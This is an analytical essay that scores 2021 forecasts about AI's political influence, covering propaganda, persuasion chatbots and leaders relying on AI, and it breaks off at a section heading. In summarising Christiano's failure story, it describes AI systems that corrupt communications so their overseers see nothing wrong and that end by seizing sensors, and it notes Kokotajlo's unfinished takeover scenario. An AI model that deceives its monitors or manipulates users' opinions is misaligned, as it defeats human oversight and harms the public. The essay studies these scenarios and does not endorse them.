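# How 2021 forecasts of AI's political influence turned out, and what they say about later scenarios of captured leaders

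## The 2021 forecasts of AI's political influence

In 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI unveiled GPT-3, a language model: a program that learns from a very large body of human writing how to continue whatever text it receives. A few people who worked on the risks of advanced AI began to write about how such programs might change politics, including who would use them for propaganda, how far they could shift opinions, and what would happen to institutions whose members relied on them. The most detailed attempt is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, a story posted in August 2021, when Kokotajlo worked at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk. It runs from 2022 to 2026, with a chapter for each year. Four other texts from about the same time cover related topics, and their authors differed a good deal over how much would change and how fast.

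### A history written one year at a time

*What 2026 looks like* is a scenario forecast, meaning a dated story of the future that gives the author's best single guess without assigning a probability to each statement. It grew out of a workshop. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) invited people to meet online on 25 and 26 June, write short histories of the future, and point out implausible parts of one another's drafts, for example by questioning whether the US government would really fail to act at that point. They would then revise the drafts and repeat the process. Katja Grace, the co-organiser, later objected to a passage in Kokotajlo's own story, and he added a note conceding the point. *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), a page about the wider effort by the research group AI Impacts, describes the same process, to be repeated until complaints about realism died down. The group had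 no systematic way of choosing which futures to write about, so its collection doesn't show how likely each kind of future was.

Kokotajlo wrote 2022, treated it as if it had happened, asked what would most plausibly follow in 2023, and so on. He contrasted this with the usual way of writing fiction, where the author knows the ending and arranges events to reach it. Because each chapter builds on the earlier ones, mistakes accumulate. Suppose each of the five chapters had a 60% chance of being broadly right, given that the earlier ones were. The chance that all five were right would be about 8% (0.6⁵). Kokotajlo gave no such figures, but he wrote that he expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story, and that in places he had kept something that looked implausible because he could think of nothing better. He later told Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted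 the world in 2026*, that he had never meant to express confidence in every item.

He also said that anyone who wanted to hold the divergence against him should produce a story of their own from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. That demand is reasonable for judging whether he forecast better than other people, but less so for judging how far to rely on the story, since a forecast can be more accurate than every rival and still be mostly wrong.

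### Propaganda in 2024, territories in 2026

The first big use of AI persuasion in the story is a benign effort to reduce vaccine hesitancy in 2022. By 2024, Russia and other states use language models to expand their influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to shift opinion. Astroturfing, in which a few operators pose as many ordinary people who agree, boosts much of the political material on Twitter and Reddit. Grace objected to this passage's claim that most Americans got their news from such sites, and Kokotajlo accepted that he had probably exaggerated.

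In the story, political campaigns go beyond the A/B test, in which a publisher shows two versions of a headline to different readers and keeps the one that does better. A language model drafts the variants, and a text succeeds if opinion polls show its readers moving towards a target opinion. Campaigns do a lot of this before the election that Kamala Harris wins in the story.

In Kokotajlo's forecast, technology companies also use neural networks to scan posts for hate speech, and their newsfeeds begin to nudge users away from writing it. The newsfeeds are trained to increase a score, called the reward, which is higher when the user is less likely to post something worth censoring in the next 48 hours. Chatbots are also rewarded partly for bringing users round to "better views". China pursues all this more energetically than the West, and the Communist Party, pleased with its progress in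 Xinjiang and Hong Kong, brings forward its internal date for annexing Taiwan. A bipartisan movement in America grows alarmed. Russia sets people who fear censorship against those who fear Russian interference, though Kokotajlo wrote that they would probably have quarrelled anyway.

The 2025 chapter is nearly all technical (AI systems learn to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts), and the 2026 chapter returns to politics. Propaganda has improved surprisingly fast, and the laws against it are patchy and poorly enforced. The internet has split into "territories", each with its own censorship and slant: one for the Western left, a less advanced one for the Western right, one under the Chinese Communist Party and one under Putin. Kokotajlo explains the split partly in economic terms. The models that filter and persuade are expensive to build, so small firms rent Google's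 and take on its slant. Mormons who want something different set up a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email, social network and payments, but it is buggy and years behind. Most people stay inside one territory and come to believe what it promotes. The US government and many other Western governments are in gridlock, and people call it a miracle that America has avoided civil war.

The last part of the chapter covers the views that chatbots come to express. Hundreds of millions of people use them, and users ask them millions of times a day what being a chatbot is like or what they think about politics. Inconsistent answers embarrass the company and offensive ones cause a scandal, so it retrains the model after either. Flat denials of having any feelings bore people. At least in the territory of the Western left, this filtering produces a chatbot that consistently says that some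 things hurt it, that the system is rigged, and that it longs for humans and AIs to live in harmony. Kokotajlo used the term "chatbot class consciousness" for chatbots settling on a shared account of what they are, feel and want. Chatbots in the other territories settle on other views. He left open whether any of the chatbots mean what they say.

The published story stops there, but Kokotajlo had begun a chapter for 2027. In a later comment under the post, he said the draft ended in AI takeover, with AI systems in control instead of people. When he wrote it, his median estimate for the arrival of very powerful AI was about 2029. He found takeover difficult to write about and never finished the chapter. He suspected that many readers who thought such AI was decades away had found the story reasonable without noticing that it was heading toward takeover.

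### How persuasive, and how soon

Kokotajlo (2020) had already described the idea behind the story's territories in *Persuasion Tools*, posted that November, which treated ideologies as rivals for human minds. He argued that an ideology with better persuasion tools keeps its followers and wins new ones. Because large ideologies have more money and data to improve their tools, the world drifts towards fewer and stronger ideologies. The tools ranged from campaign data analysis and news feeds to chatbots, software that coaches a human persuader, and drugs that make people suggestible. He worried most that society would reason badly just when it had to notice and solve the problems of AI safety.

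Still, he labelled the essay speculation and thought that progress would be slow and that defences would improve too, leaving "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one" (people would get somewhat worse at working out together what is true). He gave a 5% chance that persuasion would turn out to matter more than alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Change comes faster and goes further in the story he published nine months later, though he described it as his median future.

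Kokotajlo was hesitant again in December 2021. A reader reviewing the essay had drawn predictions from it, including that more than 100 million people in America and the European Union would talk to chatbots regularly, and that some government would turn out to have spent over $1 billion on automating propaganda. Kokotajlo called the predictions reasonable, but over about five years instead of two. He was unsure that any single government would ever spend that much. He was also unsure that chatbots would ever become a big deal, since the best persuasion tools might always be of some other kind. In his story four months earlier, companies trained chatbots to change their users' minds, so his doubts suggest that he was not very confident in that part of it.

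These forecasts rested on little direct evidence, because few people had tested what a language model could do for a propagandist. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had, and in May 2021 it published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which Kokotajlo linked to in his passage on Russian propaganda. Its researchers gave GPT-3 six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. The model excelled at writing varied short messages on a theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It did well at building a story from a headline and reasonably well at rewriting news articles with a new slant. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, though the researchers could not tell how potential believers would respond. For messages aimed at particular groups, and for persuasion, they paired it with a person who wrote the prompts and picked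 the best results.

The persuasion test bears most on politics. After survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. The effect was large, but it was on survey answers about a distant issue, from people who had been given the messages to read. CSET considered its results a low-end estimate, because a hostile government would have more resources and fewer scruples. It gave no date or probability, and summed up the prospect as "plausibility—but not inevitability". It had shown what a propagandist could do, but said nobody knew whether governments would choose to do it.

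The most careful treatment of persuasion itself was Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion*, published at the end of 2021 and drawing heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. Barnes starts with evidence that existing methods of persuasion are weak. Only about 5% of Americans had switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and people who were easy to manipulate would presumably have fared badly during human evolution. But Barnes thought the real limit on persuasion was time. A spouse or friend probably changes a person's views far more than an advertisement does, and an AI can give anyone as much attention as a spouse or friend would.

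She defined three levels of ability, each of which an AI reaches if it works on about half of people:

- A "companion bot" forms an emotional bond over some months, and sways its user as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would.
- An "assistant bot" earns so much trust on everyday matters that its user prefers its advice to that of friends on questions the user cannot check, and lets it filter the news.
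- "Highly competent persuasion" means that a person who has been warned that the AI may be lying still comes away trusting it above every other source.

Barnes gave the companion and the assistant a 30% chance each, and the strongest level a 15% chance, of becoming technically possible with around $100 million of effort at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. These forecasts are about which technology arrives first, so passing a particular date can't show whether they were right. She called the odds "very made-up numbers" and put the whole threat at perhaps a tenth of the size of the standard alignment failures.

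In December 2021, she sketched a pessimistic, a central and an optimistic world at five and at ten years, without saying how likely each was. The five-year sketches end in late 2026.

| World | Five years (late 2026) | Ten years (late 2031) |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Authoritarian states spend about $100 million a year on propaganda research and billions on output. Internet users can hardly tell bots from people. Some 30% of young single people regularly talk to an AI companion. | People trust assistants more than friends on technical and "big picture" questions. Companies use companion bots to turn the public against regulation. |
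| Central | States nudge opinion quietly, on lesser issues. Western governments make assistants pass on official guidance, for instance about voting. Assistants are useful but limited, and learn to argue for what the user already thinks. | Assistants still tell people what they want to hear. About 1% of people give money to a cult that uses AI or regularly chat with its bot. Authoritarian states control their populations more tightly. |
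| Optimistic | Clumsy state propaganda meets with ridicule. A ban keeps romantic chatbots away from under-18s. | Most people prefer AI systems with a certificate of truthfulness. |

A fair reading of her forecasts depends on their dates. She predicted that people would trust assistants over friends in 2031, and only in the pessimistic world. In 2026, assistants in that world are still much worse than a human secretary. Official guidance through assistants appears in both worlds, in 2026 in the central one and by 2031 in the pessimistic one, so no one could tell from its arrival which of the two they were in.

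A commenter on her post described a less dramatic path that didn't involve charming chatbots. The commenter supposed that by 2026 AI would have made censorship a hundred times cheaper and political content twice as persuasive as in 2020, and that this alone would be dangerous. Kokotajlo also replied, saying he had asked GPT-3 five times for its opinion of a bill to stop chatbots from persuading people. Two answers favoured the bill, two opposed it, and one was confused. He took this as mild support for his guess that chatbots would start to argue on their own behalf without any company telling them to.

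### Leaders who depend on AI

Propaganda influences governments through the public, but an AI can also influence them more directly, by advising officials. Writers on AI risk can use the term *elite capture* to mean that leaders, executives or officials rely on an AI so heavily that it, or whoever controls it, steers their decisions. (Development economists use the same phrase for well-placed people who divert public resources to themselves.) Elite capture and mass propaganda can each happen without the other. For example, an AI could capture a minister without changing any voter's mind.

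In *What 2026 looks like*, AI influences politicians only indirectly, through propaganda that distorts the ideas around them. The politicians fail because they are "products of this memetic environment" and hold distorted views for the same reason their voters do. The AI assistants of 2026 help with everyday tasks such as ordering toothpaste and reviewing cover letters, but no official asks an AI what to do.

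Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, posted in April 2021, describes how people in charge come to rely on AI. "Outer alignment" is the problem of choosing a training target that captures what people really want. In the story, AI systems first take on work that people can still check, such as running factories, picking investments, and helping the US Department of Defense decide what to buy and how to deploy it. Then the work becomes too fast and complicated to follow, and people start to judge it by results, such as a rising account balance or cities that stay safe in war games. In one early failure, drones in a war game let the enemy take a city, so long as they can corrupt the city's communications to make everything look fine. People respond to such failures by adding more sensors and auditors, and before long AI systems run the monitoring too.

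By this stage chief executives mostly decide what to delegate, and they need talking points from AI assistants to sound as if they understand their companies. Some regulators adopt policies that lobbyists push with AI help. The generals cannot understand their own automated army. A country could in principle stop, but AI forecasts show what would happen to it if China carried on. In the end the machines seize the sensors, and the people are dead or powerless. In this story people come to depend on AI mainly because they face competition and the advice is good, so nobody has to charm or deceive them into it at the start.

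Christiano gave no dates for his story and did not present it as the most likely future. In it, alignment is somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He guessed that 3 to 30 years would pass between a "kind of weird" world and the singularity, when AI progress escapes human control. The story is near the short end of that range, which felt a bit fast to him.

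Barnes discussed reliance on AI in terms of trust, and the people in her sketches who defer to assistants are ordinary users. She placed AI that could do 90% of a chief executive's job at a later stage, when she expected the outcome to depend mostly on whether alignment had succeeded. None of the five texts describes a head of government who takes policy from a chatbot.

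## Turning a story into claims that can be scored

The 2021 texts were not written as lists of predictions, so anyone scoring them must first decide what counts as a single prediction, when it fell due and what would show it to be wrong. These decisions can change the result a lot. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) looked at old forecasts that reached ten years ahead or more, but he could learn little about how accurate such forecasts tend to be. The forecasts were often too vague to judge, and some precise ones depended on facts that nobody could look up reliably. Few included a numerical confidence level. There was also usually no simple method to compare them with, so it was hard to tell how difficult a correct forecast had been. The 2021 texts mostly look only about five years ahead, but they have the same problems.

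### The scale that Arb Research used

A scale from a study of three science fiction writers partly addresses this. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked a group called Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, without first checking whether they had been right. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that Arb ignored their fiction, searched 475 files of books, essays and interviews for predictions, and scored each one separately for correctness and difficulty.

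| Score | Correctness | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unambiguously wrong | |
| 1 | Ambiguous or near miss | Already generally known |
| 2 | Unambiguously right | Expert consensus |
| 3 | | Speculative but on trend |
| 4 | | Above trend, or oddly detailed |
| 5 | | Prescient, with no trend to go on |

Multiplying the two gives a number from 0 to 10, which is high when a writer was right about something hard to predict. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judged the three writers not great but not terrible.

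The difficulty score makes up for the lack of a baseline. In his studies of expert forecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same. A random guesser would be right one time in three, so Tetlock could tell how much better the experts did. A statement in a story doesn't come with a list of alternatives, so someone has to judge how surprising it was, and people disagree about that. Karnofsky was impressed by Clarke's 1964 prediction that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth, and objected when Arb lowered its difficulty to 3.

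Multiplying correctness by difficulty also loses information. A wrong prediction gets 0 whether it was a long shot or contradicted what everyone knew. A half-right prediction at difficulty 5 gets 5, while a fully right one at difficulty 2 gets only 4, so an author can score well with bold, vague statements. It is safer to report both scores and use the product only for comparison with other graders.

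A hit rate depends a lot on how you count predictions scored between right and wrong. Asimov had 23 predictions right, 29 wrong and 14 in the middle. Karnofsky left out the 14 and got a hit rate of 44%, but it falls to 35% if they count as misses. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded ten forecasts from 2025 as two hits, five partials and three misses. Its hit rate is 20% if the partials count as misses, 40% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as hits.

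In Arb's scheme, a 1 can mean that a prediction came half true or that nobody could settle it. Political forecasts need to separate these cases because states and campaigns hide much of what they do. In the 2024 chapter of *What 2026 looks like*, for example, the Chinese Communist Party brings forward its internal date for annexing Taiwan. That could have happened without any outsider learning of it, and a 1 would give the forecast credit just because the facts are secret. The outcome score here therefore keeps Arb's three values, with 1 for partly right or ambiguous, but adds a verdict of "cannot tell" for claims that the evidence doesn't settle, and leaves those claims out of the average. If 14 claims average 0.5 and the facts about another six are unknown, scoring the six as 1 would raise the average to 0.65.

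The other addition is a cause check, a separate judgment of whether AI caused the outcome, as the forecast said it would. Arb needed this less because Karnofsky cared most about what technology would be able to do. Asimov's prediction that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, for example, was correct whatever the reason. Political forecasts tend to include a cause. Kokotajlo attributed gridlock in Western governments to propaganda. If the gridlock happened for other reasons, he would be right about the outcome but wrong about AI's role, which is the part that matters for later forecasts.

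### From a chapter to a list of claims

The first step is to extract every statement about politics, public opinion or government in which AI plays a part. This rule excludes Kamala Harris's predicted victory in 2024. She lost, but Kokotajlo didn't write that AI would decide the election. Statements are easy to miss. Jonny Spicer, who graded the chapters for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), overlooked the claim about vaccine hesitancy in 2022 because it appears in the 2024 chapter. An AI model he was testing found it but invented a due date of 2030 for the Taiwan claim. Omissions don't count as claims, so Kokotajlo's silence about officials asking chatbots for advice isn't a forecast that none would.

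The next step is to split sentences into separate claims. A sentence holds more than one claim if part of it could be true while the rest was false. How finely sentences are split affects the score. If a text has one simple sentence that is right and one three-part sentence that is wrong in every part, its hit rate is 50% when each sentence counts once and 25% when each part counts. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had AI models extract predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov several times. The more consistent of two models found between 12 and 17 predictions, while Arb had found 14.

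Each claim then needs a deadline. For *What 2026 looks like*, this is normally the end of the year the chapter describes. If something happened early and was still going on in that year, it counts as on time. If it happened late but before the cut-off on 6 December 2026, it scores at most 1.

Barnes's three worlds for late 2026 are alternatives, so the claims come only from her central world, which is the closest thing she gave to a best guess. Arb gave undated predictions the average time horizon of the author's dated ones, but Christiano's story has no dates to average. His claims therefore get a verdict only on whether the world has moved since 2021 towards what he described, and they don't count in the totals.

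The last thing to settle before scoring is what evidence would count:

- A claim that somebody did something, such as rewarding a chatbot for changing minds, needs a document, a court record or an investigation that names who did it.
- A claim about how common something was needs a measurement with a known total.
- A claim that messages changed opinions needs a persuasion effect: the average change in a stated opinion, measured against a control group in percentage points.

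One kind of evidence can't replace another. CSET's experiments with GPT-3, for example, can't show whether any government was using a language model for propaganda.

Each claim then receives up to three verdicts. The outcome score depends only on the test. The difficulty score depends on what an informed reader knew when the text appeared, not on how obvious the claim looks in 2026. The cause check applies only to claims with an outcome score of 1 or 2, and its answer (yes, partly, no or cannot tell) does not change that score.

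### A worked example

In the 2024 chapter, Kokotajlo wrote that most of America gets its news from Twitter, Reddit and similar sites, and that AI-enabled astroturfing boosts "much of the politically-relevant content there". The sentence contains a premise about where people get news, a claim about how much astroturfing there is and, implicitly, a claim about its effect.

Kokotajlo gave up the premise after Grace objected. He still expected social media and aggregators to become more dominant by 2024, but didn't know whether they would pass 50%, so there is no forecast to score. The premise would have been hard to score anyway, because it's unclear whether people had to get only some of their news from social media or use it as their main source. If 55% of adults saw some news there and 20% called it their main source, the premise would be right on the first reading but wrong on the second.

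The score for the claim about volume depends on the definition of "much". Suppose investigators found that AI astroturfing had boosted 4% of the political posts on one large platform in 2024. The claim would score 2 under a loose test that required only one proven case of AI astroturfing on such a platform, but 0 under a strict test that required more than half of all political posts to be boosted. The loose test is too easy, since a single network of fake accounts would meet it, and the strict test requires more than "much" usually means.

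A more reasonable test lies in between. The claim scores 2 if AI-run accounts boosted at least 25% of political posts, or of the views of such posts, in a sound sample from a large platform. It scores 1 if the share was at least 5% but below 25%, and 0 if it was lower. The invented figure of 4% therefore scores 0, though it would score 1 if the lower limit were 3%, and there is no strong reason to prefer 5%. If nobody measured the share, the result is "cannot tell", even if investigators exposed many individual networks.

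The sentence doesn't say that astroturfing changed anyone's mind, but most readers would take it to mean that the propaganda matters, because it comes in a list of problems AI is causing. Later in the chapter, Kokotajlo wrote that it was too early to say how all this was affecting society. In the 2026 chapter, public debate is clearly worse, and the decline seems to be speeding up, "perhaps because AI is helping". A fair due date for the effect is therefore 2026, and the test should look for changes in what people think or do, since the claim about volume could be right even if nobody read the posts.

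### How scoring goes wrong

Vague quantities make other claims hard to score too. Kokotajlo wrote that campaigns use AI persuasion "a lot" and that censorship is "widespread". Muehlhauser gives an older example, a 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Given how the internet grew, it came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Scorers can make the verdict checkable by writing a number into the test, but they have to choose that number themselves because the author didn't give one.

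Hindsight can affect the choice of test. In a comment under Spicer's evaluation, Kokotajlo conceded that the separate Mormon internet "totally didn't happen". He then suggested that maybe things were basically on track, since Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had created Truth Social, but added that Twitter still had a lot of left-wing users. He was half joking, but a scorer who looks for events that resemble a forecast will nearly always find some. The best protection is to choose a test that a reader in 2021 would have accepted. Nobody can do this perfectly in December 2026, so where a loose and a strict reading lead to different scores, the reader should see both.

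A forecast can also come true because an existing trend continued. Censorship in the story is increasing "as it has for the last decade or two", so predicting it correctly deserves a difficulty score of 1. Kokotajlo himself described the frightening developments in his 2026 chapter as extensions of long-running trends, much as he had played down Russia's part in dividing Americans. In such cases, scorers have to use the cause check to determine whether AI affected the trend at all.

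Many of the claims depend on one another. In the story, the internet splits into territories, most people stay in one of them, and they come to believe what it promotes. If the internet never splits, all three claims fail. If the verdicts on *n* claims have an average correlation *r*, they are worth roughly *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent verdicts. With 20 claims and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Nobody knows the true correlation, but small differences between total scores don't mean much.

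Finding no covert operation is strong evidence that there wasn't one only if investigators would probably have caught it. Suppose the chance that an operation took place was 50% before anyone investigated. If investigators had a 90% chance of catching a real operation, finding nothing lowers the chance that one took place to about 9%. If they had only a 10% chance of catching it, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 47%. A score of 0 is justified where people with good access searched and found nothing. Otherwise the verdict should be "cannot tell".

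### Why a Brier score doesn't work here

The usual way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

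*What 2026 looks like* gives no probabilities for its statements, so anyone calculating a Brier score would have to make them up. Suppose 12 of 20 claims came true. Kokotajlo's score would be 0.40 if the scorer assumes he was certain of every claim, 0.33 at 90% confidence, and 0.24 at 60%. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, so the same record looks much worse than that or slightly better, depending on the confidence assumed. Spicer calls the measure inappropriate for predictions of this sort. Karnofsky didn't ask Arb to work out how confident the three writers had been. He was more interested in whether they had said things that were both non-obvious and right, which he saw as separate from whether they knew how uncertain they were.

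Barnes's probabilities can't be used either, since they have no due date.

### The claims

The 23 claims below follow these rules. Where two parts of a claim are too closely tied to split, meeting one of them scores 1.

| No. | Claim | Source | Due | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | **Covert online propaganda** | | | |
| 1 | Russia and other states use language models to make more propaganda for less money | *What 2026 looks like* | 2024 | Investigators or AI companies trace such use to Russia and at least one other state, and show that output grew or costs fell |
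| 2 | AI astroturfing boosts much of the political content on large social platforms | *What 2026 looks like* | 2024 | A sound sample puts the share at 25% or more (5% to 25% scores 1) |
| 3 | AI propaganda makes public debate noticeably worse | *What 2026 looks like* | 2026 | Studies outside the laboratory find that it changed what people think or do |
| 4 | China uses AI persuasion more energetically than the West | *What 2026 looks like* | 2024 | Documents or comparative studies show wider use in China |
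| 5 | The Chinese Communist Party brings forward its internal date for annexing Taiwan | *What 2026 looks like* | 2024 | A party document or well-sourced intelligence shows the change |
| | **Persuasion in political campaigns** | | | |
| 6 | The first major use of AI persuasion is to reduce vaccine hesitancy | *What 2026 looks like* | 2022 | A large health campaign used AI to write or choose its messages, before any comparable political use |
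| 7 | Developers train some models to shift opinion, using poll results as the reward | *What 2026 looks like* | 2024 | A named campaign, company or state did so outside research |
| 8 | Political campaigns do "a lot" of AI message-writing and testing for effect on opinion | *What 2026 looks like* | 2024 | Most large US campaigns did so before the presidential election (a few score 1) |
| 9 | AI propaganda grows more powerful, surprisingly fast | *What 2026 looks like* | 2026 | In comparable experiments, newer models have clearly larger persuasion effects |
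| | **What chatbots and feeds tell people** | | | |
| 10 | Newsfeeds steer users away from writing posts that would merit censorship | *What 2026 looks like* | 2024 | Documents or staff of a large platform confirm that its ranking system had this aim |
| 11 | Companies reward chatbots partly for bringing users round to "better views" | *What 2026 looks like* | 2024 | Documents or staff confirm that changing users' opinions raised the reward |
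| 12 | Companies retrain chatbots after public anger over their political or moral answers | *What 2026 looks like* | 2026 | At least two major companies did so |
| 13 | Western chatbots settle on a shared account of their feelings and of an unjust system ("chatbot class consciousness") | *What 2026 looks like* | 2026 | Most leading chatbots consistently give such an account in reply to neutral questions |
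| 14 | Assistants learn to argue for what the user already thinks | Barnes, central world | Late 2026 | In controlled tests, leading assistants shift their answers on disputed questions towards the user's stated view |
| | **A divided internet, regulation and gridlock** | | | |
| 15 | The internet splits into a few large territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda | *What 2026 looks like* | 2026 | Usage data show a few separate groups of services that block and promote different views |
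| 16 | Most people stay mostly inside one territory | *What 2026 looks like* | 2026 | Usage data show this for more than half of internet users |
| 17 | People take on the opinions that their territory promotes | *What 2026 looks like* | 2026 | Studies that follow people over time separate this from people choosing services they already agree with |
| 18 | Laws against AI propaganda are patchy and often poorly enforced | *What 2026 looks like* | 2026 | Several countries have such laws, the laws have large gaps, and many breaches go unpunished |
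| 19 | Western governments make AI assistants pass on official guidance, for instance about voting | Barnes, central world | Late 2026 | At least two Western countries have binding rules to this effect |
| 20 | The US and many other Western governments are in gridlock | *What 2026 looks like* | 2026 | Legislatures pass clearly fewer major laws and budgets than before 2021 |
| | **Officials and executives relying on AI** | | | |
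| 21 | AI helps the US Department of Defense decide what to buy and how to deploy it | *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | None | Direction only: such use has grown since 2021 |
| 22 | Chief executives need talking points from AI to sound as if they understand their companies | *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | None | Direction only: executives rely on AI more for explanations of their own business |
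| 23 | Regulators adopt policies that lobbyists push with AI help | *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | None | Direction only: documented cases have become more common |

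## Scoring the claims about covert online propaganda

Whether AI propaganda arrived on time depends on what you measure. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, praised most of Kokotajlo's 2021 story but listed the predicted rise in AI propaganda among its misses. Yet by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, were regularly closing accounts run by Russian, Chinese and Iranian propagandists. Both can be true, because states can use AI to produce more propaganda without it reaching many readers, making up a larger share of political content, or changing anyone's opinion.

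There is good evidence about output but much less about share and effect, so three of the five numbered claims are scored "cannot tell". The last two rows come from Barnes's pessimistic world for late 2026 and don't count towards the totals.

| No. | Claim | Outcome | Difficulty | Did AI cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia and other states use language models to make more propaganda for less money | 2 | 3 | Partly |
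| 2 | AI astroturfing boosts much of the political content on large social platforms | Cannot tell | 4 | |
| 3 | AI propaganda makes public debate noticeably worse | Cannot tell | 3 | |
| 4 | China uses AI persuasion more energetically than the West | 1 | 2 | Partly |
| 5 | The Chinese Communist Party brings forward its internal date for annexing Taiwan | Cannot tell | 3 | |
| | Authoritarian states spend about $100 million a year on propaganda research and billions on output | Cannot tell | 3 | |
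| | Internet users can hardly tell bots from people | 1 | 3 | Yes |

### How much states produce

The best measurement of output comes from a single website, DCWeekly.org, which belonged to a Russian-backed propaganda network that the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed in December 2023. The site's operators adopted AI tools while it was running, and *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared its articles from before and after the change. The study examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output had doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. In a survey experiment, the later articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

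The comparison has no control group, and the operators could also have raised output by hiring more people or getting more money at about the time they adopted AI. Still, a publisher that rushes out twice as many articles would normally publish worse ones, and these were no less persuasive. The result also fits the laboratory evidence. *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that text from GPT-3 persuaded people nearly as well as real Russian and Iranian propaganda.

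The test for the first claim also requires a second state by the end of 2024. In May 2024, OpenAI published its findings on covert campaigns that had used its models. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* counted five, including Spamouflage, a network that Meta had attributed to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The claim therefore scores 2. A stricter scorer might require measured growth in two states instead of one and give the claim a 1.

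I'ts difficulty is 3, because CSET had shown in 2021 that the method worked but had declined to predict that governments would adopt it.

 Someone who read CSET's report as the expert consensus would give it a 2.

AI only partly explains the growth, since some of the more elaborate Russian operations did most of their work without it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Its website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles linked to the institute's experts and found that the operators had copied 34 of them. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts that advertised the site.

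A second fake think tank, the Social Research Center, relied on human labour. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that its Russian operators recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The recruits produced much of the centre's published research, while the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, among other things.

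### China's campaigns and their cost

The most detailed evidence about China came to light because someone asked ChatGPT to edit a status report. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The requested plan included negative comments about her, complaints from invented foreign residents, and anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

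Other status reports described what the user called "cyber special operations", which involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models run on the operators' own machines. The user mentioned more than 100 tactics, many of which need no AI. Operators provoked a dissident into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of another dissident. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives.

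Private firms do some of this work too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns, one of them probably run by a technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. The company's staff used an American chatbot to pose as Americans and blame data centres for rising electricity bills.

This evidence shows that China uses AI for propaganda on a large scale, but not that it does so more energetically than the West, as the forecast claimed. American AI companies look for foreign propagandists among their users, and they would not see a Western agency that ran its own models, just as they could not see the Chinese operators who did. OpenAI also has an interest in the comparison, since it presents its work as a defence of "democratic AI" and was itself a target of one of the campaigns. The score is 1 because only the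 Chinese half of the comparison is documented, and the evidence of AI use is mostly from 2025 and 2026, after the claim's due date. The difficulty is only 2 because the party's propaganda department had already published plans to use AI for "thought management", as Barnes noted in 2021.

The fifth claim stays at "cannot tell" because none of these status reports concerns the party's timetable for Taiwan. A campaign against a Japanese politician who talks about defending the island shows that Taiwan matters to Beijing, but it is not evidence that the timetable has changed.

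Barnes's spending figures are also hard to check. One of the few budgets to surface comes from a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who asked ChatGPT to help with proposals for interference campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious proposal would have cost up to $600,000 a year, and OpenAI found no sign that it was carried out. The Chinese effort was clearly bigger. If 500 people worked on it at $40,000 each, the payroll would be $20 million a year. A payroll of $1 billion would require 25,000 people at that salary.

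But that counts only covert work. Barnes guessed in 2021 that the world spent tens of billions of dollars a year on propaganda of all kinds. If authoritarian states account for $20 billion of that, and a tenth of their spending now goes to material written or translated with AI, they already spend $2 billion a year on such material. Whether her figure came true depends largely on whether a state broadcaster's use of a chatbot counts. The exposed operations offer no evidence of the separate $100 million for research.

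### What share of political content it makes up

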